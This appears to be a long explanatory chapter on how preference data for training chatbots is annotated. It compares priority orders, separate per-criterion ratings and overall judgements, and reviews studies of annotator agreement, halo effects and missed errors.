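The table still shows that every pair is a conflict pair, and developers can still apply a strict priority order to it. But it now records A's losses to B and C on helpfulness identically, although the gap is two points in one case and four in the other. Without the sizes of the gaps, developers can no longer let a much more helpful answer win when it is only slightly less truthful. They also cannot reject every answer with a truthfulness score below 4, because a comparison does not show whether both answers are bad.

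Comparisons also have advantages. An annotator who becomes stricter during the day will lower both scores but probably still choose the same winner. Comparisons also separate outputs that would both get a 4. This is why the HelpSteer2 annotators rated two responses in a row and the *Z-Reward* annotators compared images after scoring them. Both schemes keep the levels of a rating and gain some of the precision of a comparison.

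### What separate ratings cost

Separate ratings take more answers per prompt than pairwise comparisons unless there are many responses. Wang and colleagues defended the original HelpSteer scheme as easier to scale, since the number of ratings grows in proportion to the number of responses, while the number of possible pairs grows with its square. But with five attributes and *n* responses, an annotator gives 5*n* ratings or makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, so ratings take fewer answers only above 11 responses. The first HelpSteer had four responses per prompt, which required 20 ratings instead of six comparisons. HelpSteer2 cut the number of responses to two, partly to reduce the mental load on annotators.

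Longer lists of criteria require even more work. Glaese and colleagues had people check old dialogues against all the rules, but showed each rater at most five rules per dialogue to avoid fatigue. The *VisionReward* annotators gave 5 million answers for 81,000 images and videos, or about 60 each. After Xu and colleagues balanced the yes and no answers, only about 187,000 of them remained in the training sets.

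Different groups of annotators can use even a well-defined scale differently. In HelpSteer3-Preference, labels from one vendor's annotators clustered around "better", while those from another vendor's clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first vendor had trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, though the second vendor's prompts may also have been easier. These were graded comparisons, but ratings can have the same problem, and the consequences are worse if different groups rate different criteria. A harsh group rating truthfulness and a generous group rating helpfulness would unintentionally shift the balance between the two criteria.

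Coarse scales also produce ties. One training example for HelpSteer annotators shows two summaries of a text about blue light. Both score 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and 2 for verbosity, and they differ only in the complexity of their language. In HelpSteer2 the average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4, so coherence seldom distinguishes two responses.

Annotators may be unable to rate some criteria separately, and designers may not ask them to. LAION's *Guidelines* for Open Assistant, a chatbot dataset built by volunteers, include scales for quality, humour, creativity, politeness and harmlessness. But volunteers are supposed to judge quality "first and foremost" by factual accuracy and helpfulness. If these two conflict, each volunteer has to decide privately how to weigh them, just as with an overall preference. Separate ratings therefore preserve only the conflicts between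 criteria that the designers listed separately.

A list of criteria can also be incomplete. Some participants in the Sparrow study tried to make the chatbot say something harmful, without targeting a particular rule. At least 19 of 566 such dialogues contained a kind of harm that none of the specific rules covered. Raters given only those rules could not have recorded it.

### Six numbers and no winner

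Ratings alone cannot determine the better answer in a conflict pair. Any two of the painkiller answers form such a pair, and A, B or C could win depending on the rule used to combine their six ratings.

Defenders of separate ratings value having an explicit rule for combining them, but that rule still has to be chosen or learned from data. Xu and colleagues learned the weight of each checklist answer from a separate set of image pairs for which people had chosen an overall winner. About 20,000 of the 44,000 pairs came from the *ImageReward* data, whose annotators had been given a priority order for the criteria. The weights therefore partly reflect that order, even though the checklist doesn't rank the criteria.

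When Xu and colleagues used their model to select training pairs for an image generator, they instead kept a pair only if one image did at least as well as the other on every dimension. This avoids ranking the dimensions, but it removes the conflict pairs from training. The rule would exclude all three painkiller pairs, so the chatbot would learn nothing from them about how to trade truthfulness against helpfulness.

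## Asking for one overall judgement

An annotator who picks the better answer overall also resolves any conflict between the criteria. The developers need no rule for combining criteria, and they don't have to drop pairs whose criteria conflict. In the painkiller example, the annotator can pick B because its error is less dangerous than C's, although no weighted sum could pick B.

### Why leave the weighing to annotators

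The right trade-off depends on the prompt. A wrong fact ruins an answer about drug doses but hardly matters in a limerick. *CriterAlign* (2026), a method for judging code with language models, compares two responses criterion by criterion, then leaves the final choice to a language model that makes an overall judgement. It does this instead of using a fixed weighted sum because a large gap in correctness may outweigh several small advantages in style, while in web design the look of the page may be decisive.

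Fixed weights can favour a wrong answer. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, describe two answers to a question about the capital of France. One correctly names Paris, while the other gets the capital wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights, the second answer scores higher because it meets more criteria. Yang and colleagues had a language model decide, for each prompt, which of any two criteria mattered more, and turned these decisions into weights. On six sets of preference data, the resulting scores favoured the preferred answer more often than equally weighted scores did.

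This result supports the premise that weights should vary, but not the conclusion that annotators must do the weighing. Yang and colleagues still used a weighted sum, and a machine set the weights. Their criteria also differed from prompt to prompt, so the result is mainly evidence against equal weights.

A better reason to ask annotators for an overall judgement is that no list of criteria is complete. Sparrow's testers found kinds of harm that none of its specific rules covered. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) points out that a broad question such as "Which output is better?" can reveal "unknown unknowns", qualities that the designers did not think to name. If an answer about painkillers is accurate and thorough but contemptuous of the person asking, an annotator can mark it down even though neither truthfulness nor helpfulness covers contempt.

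Overall judgements are also quick. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid annotators £0.30 to give two answers an overall score each and £0.60 to check the same two answers for a list of errors. They aimed for similar hourly pay, so the checks probably took about twice as long. But an overall judgement is quick only if the annotator is careless or already knows the relevant facts. Otherwise, they have to find out about ibuprofen before they can judge whether C is better than B.

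### GopherCite: two ticks and a choice

One way to make annotators look before they choose is to put a short check in front of the choice. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, did this for GopherCite, a DeepMind model that answers questions and backs up each answer with a verbatim quote from a web page. Raters saw a question with two answers and their quotes, and could tick two boxes for each answer:

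- *Plausible* meant that the answer was a reasonable, on-topic reply.
- *Supported* meant that the quote was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true.

The instructions told raters to prefer an answer if it was the only one with both ticks. Otherwise the choice was up to them. The instructions suggested that helpful answers, shorter evidence and natural English were better, but did not rank these qualities. Raters could declare a tie, and they had to explain their choice in at least seven words.

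Suppose the three painkiller answers came with quotes. A quote from a leaflet could support A, which is vague but true. B and C each contain a false claim, so a rater who knows the facts could not tick "supported" for either. A would then beat both, and the rater could choose freely only between B and C. The ticks work like a yes-or-no first criterion in a strict priority order, with overall preference as the tie-breaker.

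The reward model learned from both kinds of label. Menick and colleagues trained it on 33,242 pairs to predict which answer the rater chose and also whether each answer had both ticks. The loss was the average of the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{choice}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{ticks}}\right).$$

WebGPT's final reward model was trained only on the overall judgement. GopherCite's reward model used two ticks, one for whether an answer was sensible and one for whether the evidence supported it, but Menick and colleagues merged them into one label. An off-topic answer with good evidence therefore got the same label as a sensible answer with none.

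GopherCite also used the reward score to decline questions, replying "I don't know" when its best candidate answer scored below a threshold. Declining a little under a third of the questions raised the share of its answers that were both plausible and supported from 80% to 90% on short factual questions, and from 67% to 80% on questions that needed an explanation. The ticks may have helped here, because a threshold requires scores that mean the same thing from one question to the next, and comparisons between answers to the same question do not guarantee that.

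A "supported" answer can still be false, however. GopherCite was no more truthful than before on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions, because web pages contain many false statements that it can quote.

### What an overall score hides

Menick and colleagues dropped the "supported" box when they compared GopherCite's answers with popular answers from Reddit. Raters then often chose an answer for its structure rather than its content, which the researchers learned from the reasons raters had to write down. Most preference labels come without reasons, so they don't show how the annotator weighed the criteria. An annotator who prefers C to B may care more about detail than about accuracy, or may have missed the ibuprofen error, and the label is the same in both cases.

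Hosking and colleagues tried to recover the weights from the scores. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten types of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. Another group gave the same outputs an overall score from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. The researchers then fitted a Lasso regression, which estimates how much each error lowers the score and sets negligible effects to zero.

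Six of the ten error types affected the score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistency with the request lowered it much less. The other four types, which included harmful content and bad grammar, occurred in less than 1% of outputs, so the data provide little evidence about their effects.

The regression may understate how much people care about facts. It used the first group's error checks, which were least reliable for factual errors. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.64 for factual errors, compared with 0.94 for refusals. Such noise makes an effect look smaller than it is. The raters in the second group may also have cared about factual errors but failed to notice them.

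A second experiment suggests that they often did fail. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write more cautiously or more assertively, and compared the crowdworkers' error checks with their own more careful checks of a smaller sample. Leaving out refusals, the share of outputs marked as containing a factual error was:

| Tone of the output | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
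| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Unchanged | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in assertive outputs, which actually contained the most. Overall scores also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). This doesn't prove that a confident tone raises the score, since better answers may also sound more confident. But training on such scores risks making a model more assertive without making it more accurate. Hosking and colleagues saw a hint of this in Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF and sounded more assertive than a rival model at the same level of quality, though the two models also differed in other ways.

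The table gives little support for separate ratings, because the crowdworkers who missed the errors had been asked directly about factual errors. They also had trouble judging the criteria separately. When the researchers showed them an answer to a different prompt, they marked it down for factual errors as well as for irrelevance, though being off topic does not make a statement false.

Checking for errors seems to change the overall judgement. The crowdworkers in the first group also gave an overall score after their checks, and their scores tracked nearly every type of error more closely than the second group's did. GopherCite's ticks probably had a similar effect. Whether this is a bias or an improvement depends on whether the developers want the annotator's unprompted opinion or a considered one.

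### Measuring discretion

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, use "alignment discretion" to describe the latitude that an overall judgement gives annotators in deciding which output is better. They borrow "discretion" from law, where judges have it because legal principles often conflict and have to be weighed. But judges work within precedent and higher courts can review their decisions, while an annotator's choice usually goes straight into the training data.

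To measure discretion, Buyl and colleagues first ask which output each criterion favours. There is a *consensus* when at least one criterion favours an output and none favours the other, a *conflict* when two criteria favour different outputs, and *indifference* when no criterion favours either. Annotators need discretion only in cases of conflict or indifference, and Buyl and colleagues call an annotator's choice arbitrary when it goes against a consensus.

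For conflicts, they count how often each criterion wins. The supremacy of criterion *c* over criterion *c′* for annotator *a* is

$$\text{PS}_{c>c'}(a) = \Pr\big(a \text{ sides with } c \,\big|\, c \text{ and } c' \text{ favour different outputs}\big),$$

leaving out pairs on which the annotator has no preference. They then give each criterion a priority weight *w*, chosen so that σ(*w_c* − *w_c′*) comes as close as possible to these win rates. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with criteria as the contestants instead of outputs.

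An annotator who ranks the painkiller answers B, A, C sides with helpfulness in choosing B over A, and with truthfulness in choosing B over C and A over C. The supremacy of truthfulness is therefore 2/3, and its weight exceeds that of helpfulness by ln 2, or about 0.7. Someone who sided with truthfulness at random two times in three would get the same figures, so the method shows how often a criterion wins but not whether the annotator had a good reason for favouring it.

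Buyl and colleagues applied the method to two public safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They took 21 criteria from an earlier project on public input into AI rules and had GPT-4o judge every pair on each criterion separately. The criteria conflicted in only about 15–20% of pairs. In those pairs, no criterion won every time, but human annotators most often sided with the criteria about rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked low in HH-RLHF, which is unsurprising in data collected to reduce harm.

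The researchers also compared people with reward models and language models. In this table, "against consensus" is the share of consensus pairs on which the annotator chose the output the consensus did not favor. "Different order" is the share of pairs of criteria that the annotator ranked the opposite way from the human annotators.

| Annotator | Against consensus, HH-RLHF | Against consensus, PKU | Different order, HH-RLHF | Different order, PKU |
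|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Reward models trained on their labels | 22–23% | 13–14% | 14–21% | 16% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |

The reward models reproduced the human order of criteria fairly well, so the hidden weights do pass from the labels into the reward. The language models trained with those rewards were no closer to the human order than before training. But the test measured how well they judge answers written by others, while RLHF trains a model to write answers, and a small model may judge pairs poorly and still write in the way it was rewarded for. GPT-4o's very low figures for going against the consensus mean little, because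 GPT-4o itself defined the consensus.

"Arbitrary" is also a harsh word for the 28.9%. The annotators had never seen the 21 criteria, and some may have chosen by a quality that was not among them, as defenders of overall judgements want them to be free to do. GPT-4o may have misjudged some pairs, and a single criterion is enough for a "consensus" if the other 20 favour neither response. The human figures also pool many people, so a criterion that wins 70% of the time may be one that 70% of annotators always favour or one that all of them favour about 70% of the time.

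*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) has annotators record which guideline they relied on for each item, because the link between guideline and label is otherwise lost. From this record, a developer could see that one annotator chose C for its detail and another chose B because of the ibuprofen. The record would not show influences annotators are unaware of, such as a confident tone.

### When the same quality counts for and against

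Safety data may understate how much the weights vary, since most people agree that cruelty is bad. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,794 preferences from LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. The study kept only creative and everyday prompts that did not call for technical accuracy. Users had picked a winner in 79% of cases. When two annotators reviewed a sample of 50 pairs, they found both answers acceptable in over 92%, so users were mostly choosing between two acceptable answers.

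For each pair, GPT-4o wrote down criteria that could explain a preference for the first answer and criteria that could explain a preference for the second. Jia and colleagues then sorted all the criteria into two groups by similarity of meaning, to test whether this would separate the winners' criteria from the losers'. The result was close to chance, at 0.001 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Reading through the criteria also showed no consistent split. For example, some users preferred long, detailed answers, and others preferred short, direct ones.

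The index is weaker evidence than it looks. An algorithm that sorts criteria by meaning may well separate remarks about style from remarks about content, and the index would then be near zero even if everyone liked the same styles. GPT-4o also guessed at reasons that the users never gave. The manual reading is more convincing, and its finding that people prefer different lengths is unsurprising.

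Both sides can use the finding. If detail is welcome in one answer and tiresome in another, no fixed weight for detail can be right, and someone has to judge each case. But the data don't show whether the preference for detail depends on the prompt or the user. If it depends on the prompt, a reward model can learn when detail is welcome. If it depends on the user, a reward model given only the prompt and the answer can't tell users apart, and will learn some average of the two preferences.

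### Who should set the trade-off?

Whether annotators should weigh criteria differently depends on whose views the labels are meant to record. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call guidelines *prescriptive* if they ask annotators to apply one view, which the designers have written down. A social media company needs this kind to enforce its hate speech policy. *Descriptive* guidelines ask annotators for their own views, which is what a researcher needs to find out what people consider hateful.

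Under prescriptive guidelines, disagreement among annotators is a sign that someone misapplied the rules or that the rules need revision, but under descriptive guidelines it may be what the designers want to learn about, and a majority vote would discard it. Röttger and colleagues warn that designers who don't choose between the two end up with data that neither represents a range of views nor applies one view consistently.

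They demonstrated the contrast with 60 annotators, who labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Each group of 20 got different instructions:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

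People agreed more when they had detailed guidelines, but a short definition helped no more than having none. Designers who only tell annotators to choose the "helpful, truthful and harmless" answer are therefore probably collecting personal opinions. However, the experiment involved a single criterion, and guidelines may help less when annotators have to trade one criterion against another.

Kirk and colleagues apply this distinction to chatbot data and add another, between broad questions about which output is better and specific questions about named qualities. The two distinctions are independent. Anthropic asked specifically about helpfulness and harmlessness but let annotators decide what the words meant. GopherCite's question was broad, and Kirk and colleagues call its guidelines weakly prescriptive. They recommend broad questions when designers cannot say reliably what makes an output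 good. However, broad questions hide annotators' reasons, and annotators may take shortcuts such as judging by length.

Coyne gives three reasons why developers should defer to annotators. Annotators can extend the designers' views, have authority as representatives of the public, or supply evidence. A pharmacist who labels C as false supplies evidence, because the label gives the designers a reason to believe that C is false, whatever they thought before. Annotators can also supply evidence about public opinion, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive.

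Each role needs different people and different checks. The first three columns of this table follow Coyne, and the last shows the format that best suits each role.

| Role of the annotators | Whom to choose | Is agreement a good check? | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' views | People who judge as the designers would | Yes, including agreement with the designers | Priority order, or separate ratings with the designers' combination rule |
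| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Yes | Separate rating of the factual criterion |
| Give evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the public's views well | No | Separate rating, keeping the spread of answers |
| Exercise authority | A random, representative sample | No | Overall preference |

Asking for an overall preference is thus best justified when annotators speak for the public, because they can then settle a trade-off that has no correct answer, much as a legislature does. But few projects choose annotators to represent the public. GopherCite's instructions left raters free to choose in many pairs, yet Menick and colleagues kept only people whose preferences matched the researchers' at least 85% of the time. 24 of the first 100 applicants passed. In Coyne's terms, these raters were extending the researchers' views even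 in those pairs. Coyne holds that annotators cannot have authority if designers select them for agreeing with them.

The roles can also differ within a single answer. Coyne treats judgements about the accuracy of a medication dose as evidence, leaves the chatbot's tone mainly to the designers, and gives the public authority over political controversies. Coyne therefore advises splitting annotation into separable dimensions, each with its own annotators, instructions and checks. For the painkiller question, pharmacists could judge the facts while the company decides how chatty the chatbot should be.

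This advice is a reason to use separate labels, but it gives no method for combining them. Coyne concedes this, and replies that the three roles also apply to the question of how to weigh the labels. If the designers are entitled to decide, they can write a priority order or a formula. If the public is entitled to decide, a representative panel could give overall preferences on only the conflict pairs, which made up no more than about a fifth of the pairs that Buyl and colleagues examined. The panel would need to see the pharmacists' findings first. Otherwise, a member who overlooked the ibuprofen error would be counted as willing to accept it.

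## How consistently annotators apply each format

An annotation scheme works only if annotators can follow it. They must apply a priority order the same way as each other, keep the criteria apart when giving separate ratings, and weigh the criteria the same way from day to day when giving an overall preference. Researchers check this by comparing the labels that two people give the same item, or that one person gives it on two occasions.

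### One combined judgement or two separate ones

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) compared two of the three formats while training a chatbot to be both helpful and harmless. Annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm, such as financial crime and self-harm. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. To test whether separating the two criteria helped, the researchers had annotators label the answers from the first round of training with a single overall preference instead.

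| Judgement | Agreement between annotators | Agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness alone | 69.00% | 0.38 |
| Safety alone | 66.53% | 0.33 |
| One combined preference | 61.65% | 0.23 |

The last column assumes that two annotators who guessed would agree half the time. On that assumption, agreement beyond chance was 30–40% lower for the combined preference than for the separate judgements.

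The researchers also inspected a tenth of the labels. They approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the combined ones. The first figure is partly a result of their own rule, which was to accept a batch of labels only if at least 90% of the sample matched their judgement. Still, one would expect such a drop if annotators and researchers weighed safety against helpfulness differently and nobody had told the annotators how to weigh them.

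A chatbot trained on the combined preferences became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than the Safe RLHF chatbot's. The labels may not be the main reason, because the Safe RLHF chatbot also had a separate cost model for harm, and its training algorithm raised the penalty for harm whenever the average cost exceeded a limit. When Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with a plain safety classifier, harmlessness also improved much less.

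The experiment did not test an explicit priority order, so it is evidence against unguided overall judgements but not against written rules. A third group could have been told to choose the safer answer and to consider helpfulness only if the two were equally safe. When two answers differ in safety, this task is the same as judging safety alone, so the group might have agreed about as often as the safety judges did. It might have agreed less often if people disagree about when two answers are equally safe. Detailed guidelines greatly raised agreement in the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, which gives some reason for optimism, though that experiment used a single criterion.

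Annotators also needed training to judge the criteria separately. In early discussions, Dai and colleagues found that crowdworkers could struggle to understand the artificially separated criteria, so they wrote two guides with explanations and examples. Of 200 candidates, they kept only about 70, all of whom had matched the researchers' answer key at least 90% of the time. If agreement on one criterion is independent of agreement on the other, two of these annotators would agree on both for only about 46% of pairs. A rule that combines both labels therefore starts from less agreement than the percentage for either criterion suggests.

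### Ratings or comparisons

*Safe RLHF* changed how many questions annotators answered, while *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) changed only the form of their answers. The study used 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public data, half collected for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. Its 33 annotators, from a graduate computer science course, each labelled the same items twice, and two people labelled each pair. In one task they rated each response from 1 to 5. In the other they chose the better response, if there was one, and noted whether it was a little or much better. Both tasks asked about "quality", which the researchers deliberately left undefined.

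| Measure | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the scores, beyond chance | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Both annotators favour the same answer, or neither has a preference | 54% | 59% |
| Agreement on the winner, beyond chance | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparisons are more reliable, although developers often prefer them for that reason. The two formats also gave different winners. The same annotator reached the same verdict in both formats only 60% of the time, barely more often than two annotators using one format agreed. On the chance-corrected measure, which penalises a reversal more than a switch to or from a tie, annotators agreed with themselves across formats more (0.50) than with each other (about 0.40).

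Few items caused sharp disagreement in both formats. The overlap was 0.25, where 1 means that the same items were difficult in both. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the task than on the item. That may be too strong. With only two annotators per item, sharp disagreement is partly chance, so repeating the same task might also have produced a small overlap.

Some criteria don't seem to need five levels. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026), annotators rated questions that reviewers or language models had asked about scientific papers. They scored each question from 1 to 5 on effort, evidence and grounding in the paper. A quarter of the way through, over 85% of the ratings were 1 or 5, and the researchers switched to yes-or-no labels. The annotators were the researchers themselves, so they probably understood the scale. More likely, the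 criteria are close to yes-or-no matters, such as whether a question refers to anything specific in the paper. When Dsouza and Kovatchev asked about general quality, annotators used all five levels fairly evenly.

Some priority orders make an exception when one answer is only "slightly" less truthful than another. If annotators rate truthfulness only as 1 or 5, no two ratings differ slightly, so the exception never applies.

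### Halo effects

A halo effect occurs when one impression influences every rating. An annotator who likes the layout and thoroughness of answer C may rate it as more truthful than it is. Halo effects are hard to detect because an answer that really is good or bad on every criterion gets the same pattern of ratings.

One way to look for a halo is to ask about the criteria together and then separately. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*, did this with short texts that three systems had generated from structured data. Crowdworkers rated how informative each text was, how natural it sounded and how good it was overall. One setup asked all three questions in a single task. The other used a separate task for each question, and for naturalness it also hid the source data. With a six-point Likert scale, the results were:

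| Measure | Together | Separately |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between naturalness and overall quality | 0.54 | −0.01 |
| Correlation between informativeness and overall quality | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Agreement on overall quality | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| Agreement on naturalness | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Agreement on informativeness | 0.93 | 0.78 |

Rating each criterion in a separate task removed the link between naturalness and overall quality, but a link between informativeness and overall quality appeared. Novikova and colleagues suspect this happened because raters saw the source data in both of those tasks. If so, judgements of overall quality depend partly on what else raters are shown. Separate tasks greatly improved agreement on overall quality but reduced it for informativeness.

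Agreement on overall quality was highest, at 0.68, when the researchers combined separate tasks with a scale that had no upper limit. Raters saw the competing texts together and scored each one relative to a reference text. The texts were short and came from systems that are now obsolete, so the effects may be larger or smaller for long chatbot answers.

MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers, offers a different test. Four people judged each pair on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also gave an overall preference. They often had no preference, and *ResponseRank* (2025) counts about 26% of the annotations as ties. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, looked at judgements where at least one criterion favoured an answer and none favoured the other. They then checked how often the annotator's overall preference went to the other answer:

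| Whose criterion judgements | Contradicted by the overall preference |
|---|---|
| The annotator's own | 16 of 2,707 (0.6%) |
| The average of the other three annotators | 780 of 2,707 (28.8%) |

Pan and colleagues got much the same result when they used one other annotator instead of the average of three, so averaging does not explain the gap.

Annotators also rarely reported a conflict. In 93% of the 3,515 analysed judgements with an overall winner, the annotator favoured the same answer on every criterion they didn't mark as a tie. They may have picked a winner first and then filled in the criteria to match (a halo effect), or they may have judged each criterion honestly but seen different strengths and flaws in the answers. It isn't possible to tell which from the labels. Either way, the criterion judgements gave developers little information about the winner beyond the same annotator's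 overall preference, and a combination rule would have had few conflicts to resolve.

### What people disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about the winner and at least one had more than a slight preference. 39% of pairs diverged in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, while agreement beyond chance was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2. MultiPref annotators compared answers and HelpSteer2 annotators rated them, but the prompts and annotators also differed, so the format may not be the reason for HelpSteer2's higher agreement.

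The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and classified the causes. A pair could have more than one, and these were among the most common:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
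| Two refusals that differ in manner | 20% | 0% |

The classification depends on judgement, and the researchers agreed with one another only moderately (0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2). But errors were clearly not the main cause in either dataset.

Ranking truthfulness, harmlessness and helpfulness in order of priority would leave many of these disagreements unresolved, because they arise within helpfulness. Two annotators can both follow the ranking and still disagree about whether a 350-word answer is helpful or tiresome. Rating helpfulness separately wouldn't resolve this either, since they would give it different scores. Designers have to either specify how long an answer should be or accept that annotators will disagree on such pairs.

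### When one person gives two answers

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels don't reflect a preference the annotator held before seeing the question. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions they have no opinion on, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Others form an opinion on the spot, based on whichever of several considerations is salient at the time, so they may answer differently on another day.

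Ghafouri and colleagues found examples of both in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Changing the format would not help here, because there is hardly anything to have a preference about. Another annotator twice scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, giving it 87 and 54. That answer could seem either balanced or evasive. Separate questions about balance and directness might produce steadier scores, because the annotator would know which quality to consider each time, but the researchers did not test this.

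Wording can also change an annotator's rating. PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, includes three pairs of prompts with the same meaning. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical wording.

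In PluriHarms, such inconsistencies shifted the overall results instead of largely canceling out across many annotators, as random ones would. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

That figure shows how much the labels depend on which annotators are included, but not that the filtered labels are better. Someone who rates every prompt as extremely harmful is perfectly consistent, so part of the link between consistency and severity may come from how the researchers measured consistency. Removing inconsistent annotators could also remove a more lenient view. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

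### Flaws that look like ties

Even annotators with stable preferences can miss what matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes two reasons why people might split almost evenly between two answers. The answers may be about equally good, or one may have a serious flaw that few people notice. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing *y* over *y′* are

$$\log\frac{P(y \succ y')}{P(y' \succ y)} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta,$$

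where Δ is how much better *y* would seem after careful study and β is how much attention the annotator gives to the difference. The term η covers influences such as the order of the answers or an attractive layout. The Bradley–Terry model fits this pattern if η is zero and β is the same for every pair.

Suppose *y* is answer B and *y′* is answer C. Anyone who knows about the ibuprofen problem strongly prefers B, so Δ is large, but most annotators don't check. With made-up numbers, the model gives:

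| Situation | Δ | β | η | Share choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers of similar quality | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| A serious flaw that few people notice | 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 60% |
| The same flaw in a more polished answer | 4 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 40% |

The first two rows produce the same labels, so a reward model trained on them would treat a dangerous error as a minor difference. Collecting more labels would only estimate the 60% more precisely. In the third row, it would make the developers more confident in the wrong winner. Low attention also increases the number of labels needed to tell which answer is better. In Xing's analysis, that number grows with 1/β², so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many labels.

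The model is mainly theoretical, but Xing finds some support for it in votes on Chatbot Arena, where users compare language models. If each language model had a single score, the first model's lead over the third, measured in log-odds, would equal its lead over the second plus the second's lead over the third. The votes deviate from this by more than sampling noise would explain. Uneven attention can cause such a mismatch even when every majority favours the better model, but so can differences in taste among users.

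If the model is right, a format helps only to the extent that it makes annotators look for errors. Asking about truthfulness directly may not be enough, since crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues missed most factual errors in confident-sounding text even with a checklist. WebGPT's claim-by-claim checks probably directed more attention to errors, but they were slow.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

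High agreement does not make a label correct. If the instructions told annotators to choose the longer answer, almost all of them would agree, but the labels would be useless as a measure of quality. Even with a sensible rule such as "choose the more truthful answer", ten people who know nothing about drugs could all choose C over B because C sounds more thorough.

Testing annotators twice doesn't solve this. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every consistency check, even if the designers meant "emotionally supportive". Agreement with the researchers is a better check on whether annotators understood the instructions, but it treats the researchers' own mistakes as correct. Dai and colleagues gave this as one reason not to demand more than 90% agreement.

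In experiments with AI annotators, Pan and colleagues tested rule-following separately from judgement. Under their rule, an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none, so the annotator must not name a winner when the criteria conflict. They first gave the models the result for each criterion, so that the models only had to apply the rule. Six models without step-by-step reasoning wrongly named a winner in 9–81% of conflicts. In a further test, three models that used step-by-step reasoning made this mistake only twice in 9,720 judgements.

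The reasoning models did much worse when they had to judge the criteria themselves. Pan and colleagues took 23 conflict pairs from MultiPref on which all four human annotators had agreed about every criterion, and showed each pair in both orders. No pair had a winner according to the human judgements, but OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol still named one in 16 of 45 valid responses, and the open model Qwen3.8-27B did so in 35 of 46. Each time, the model had judged the criteria differently from the annotators, found no conflict, and named a winner by applying the rule correctly to its own judgements.

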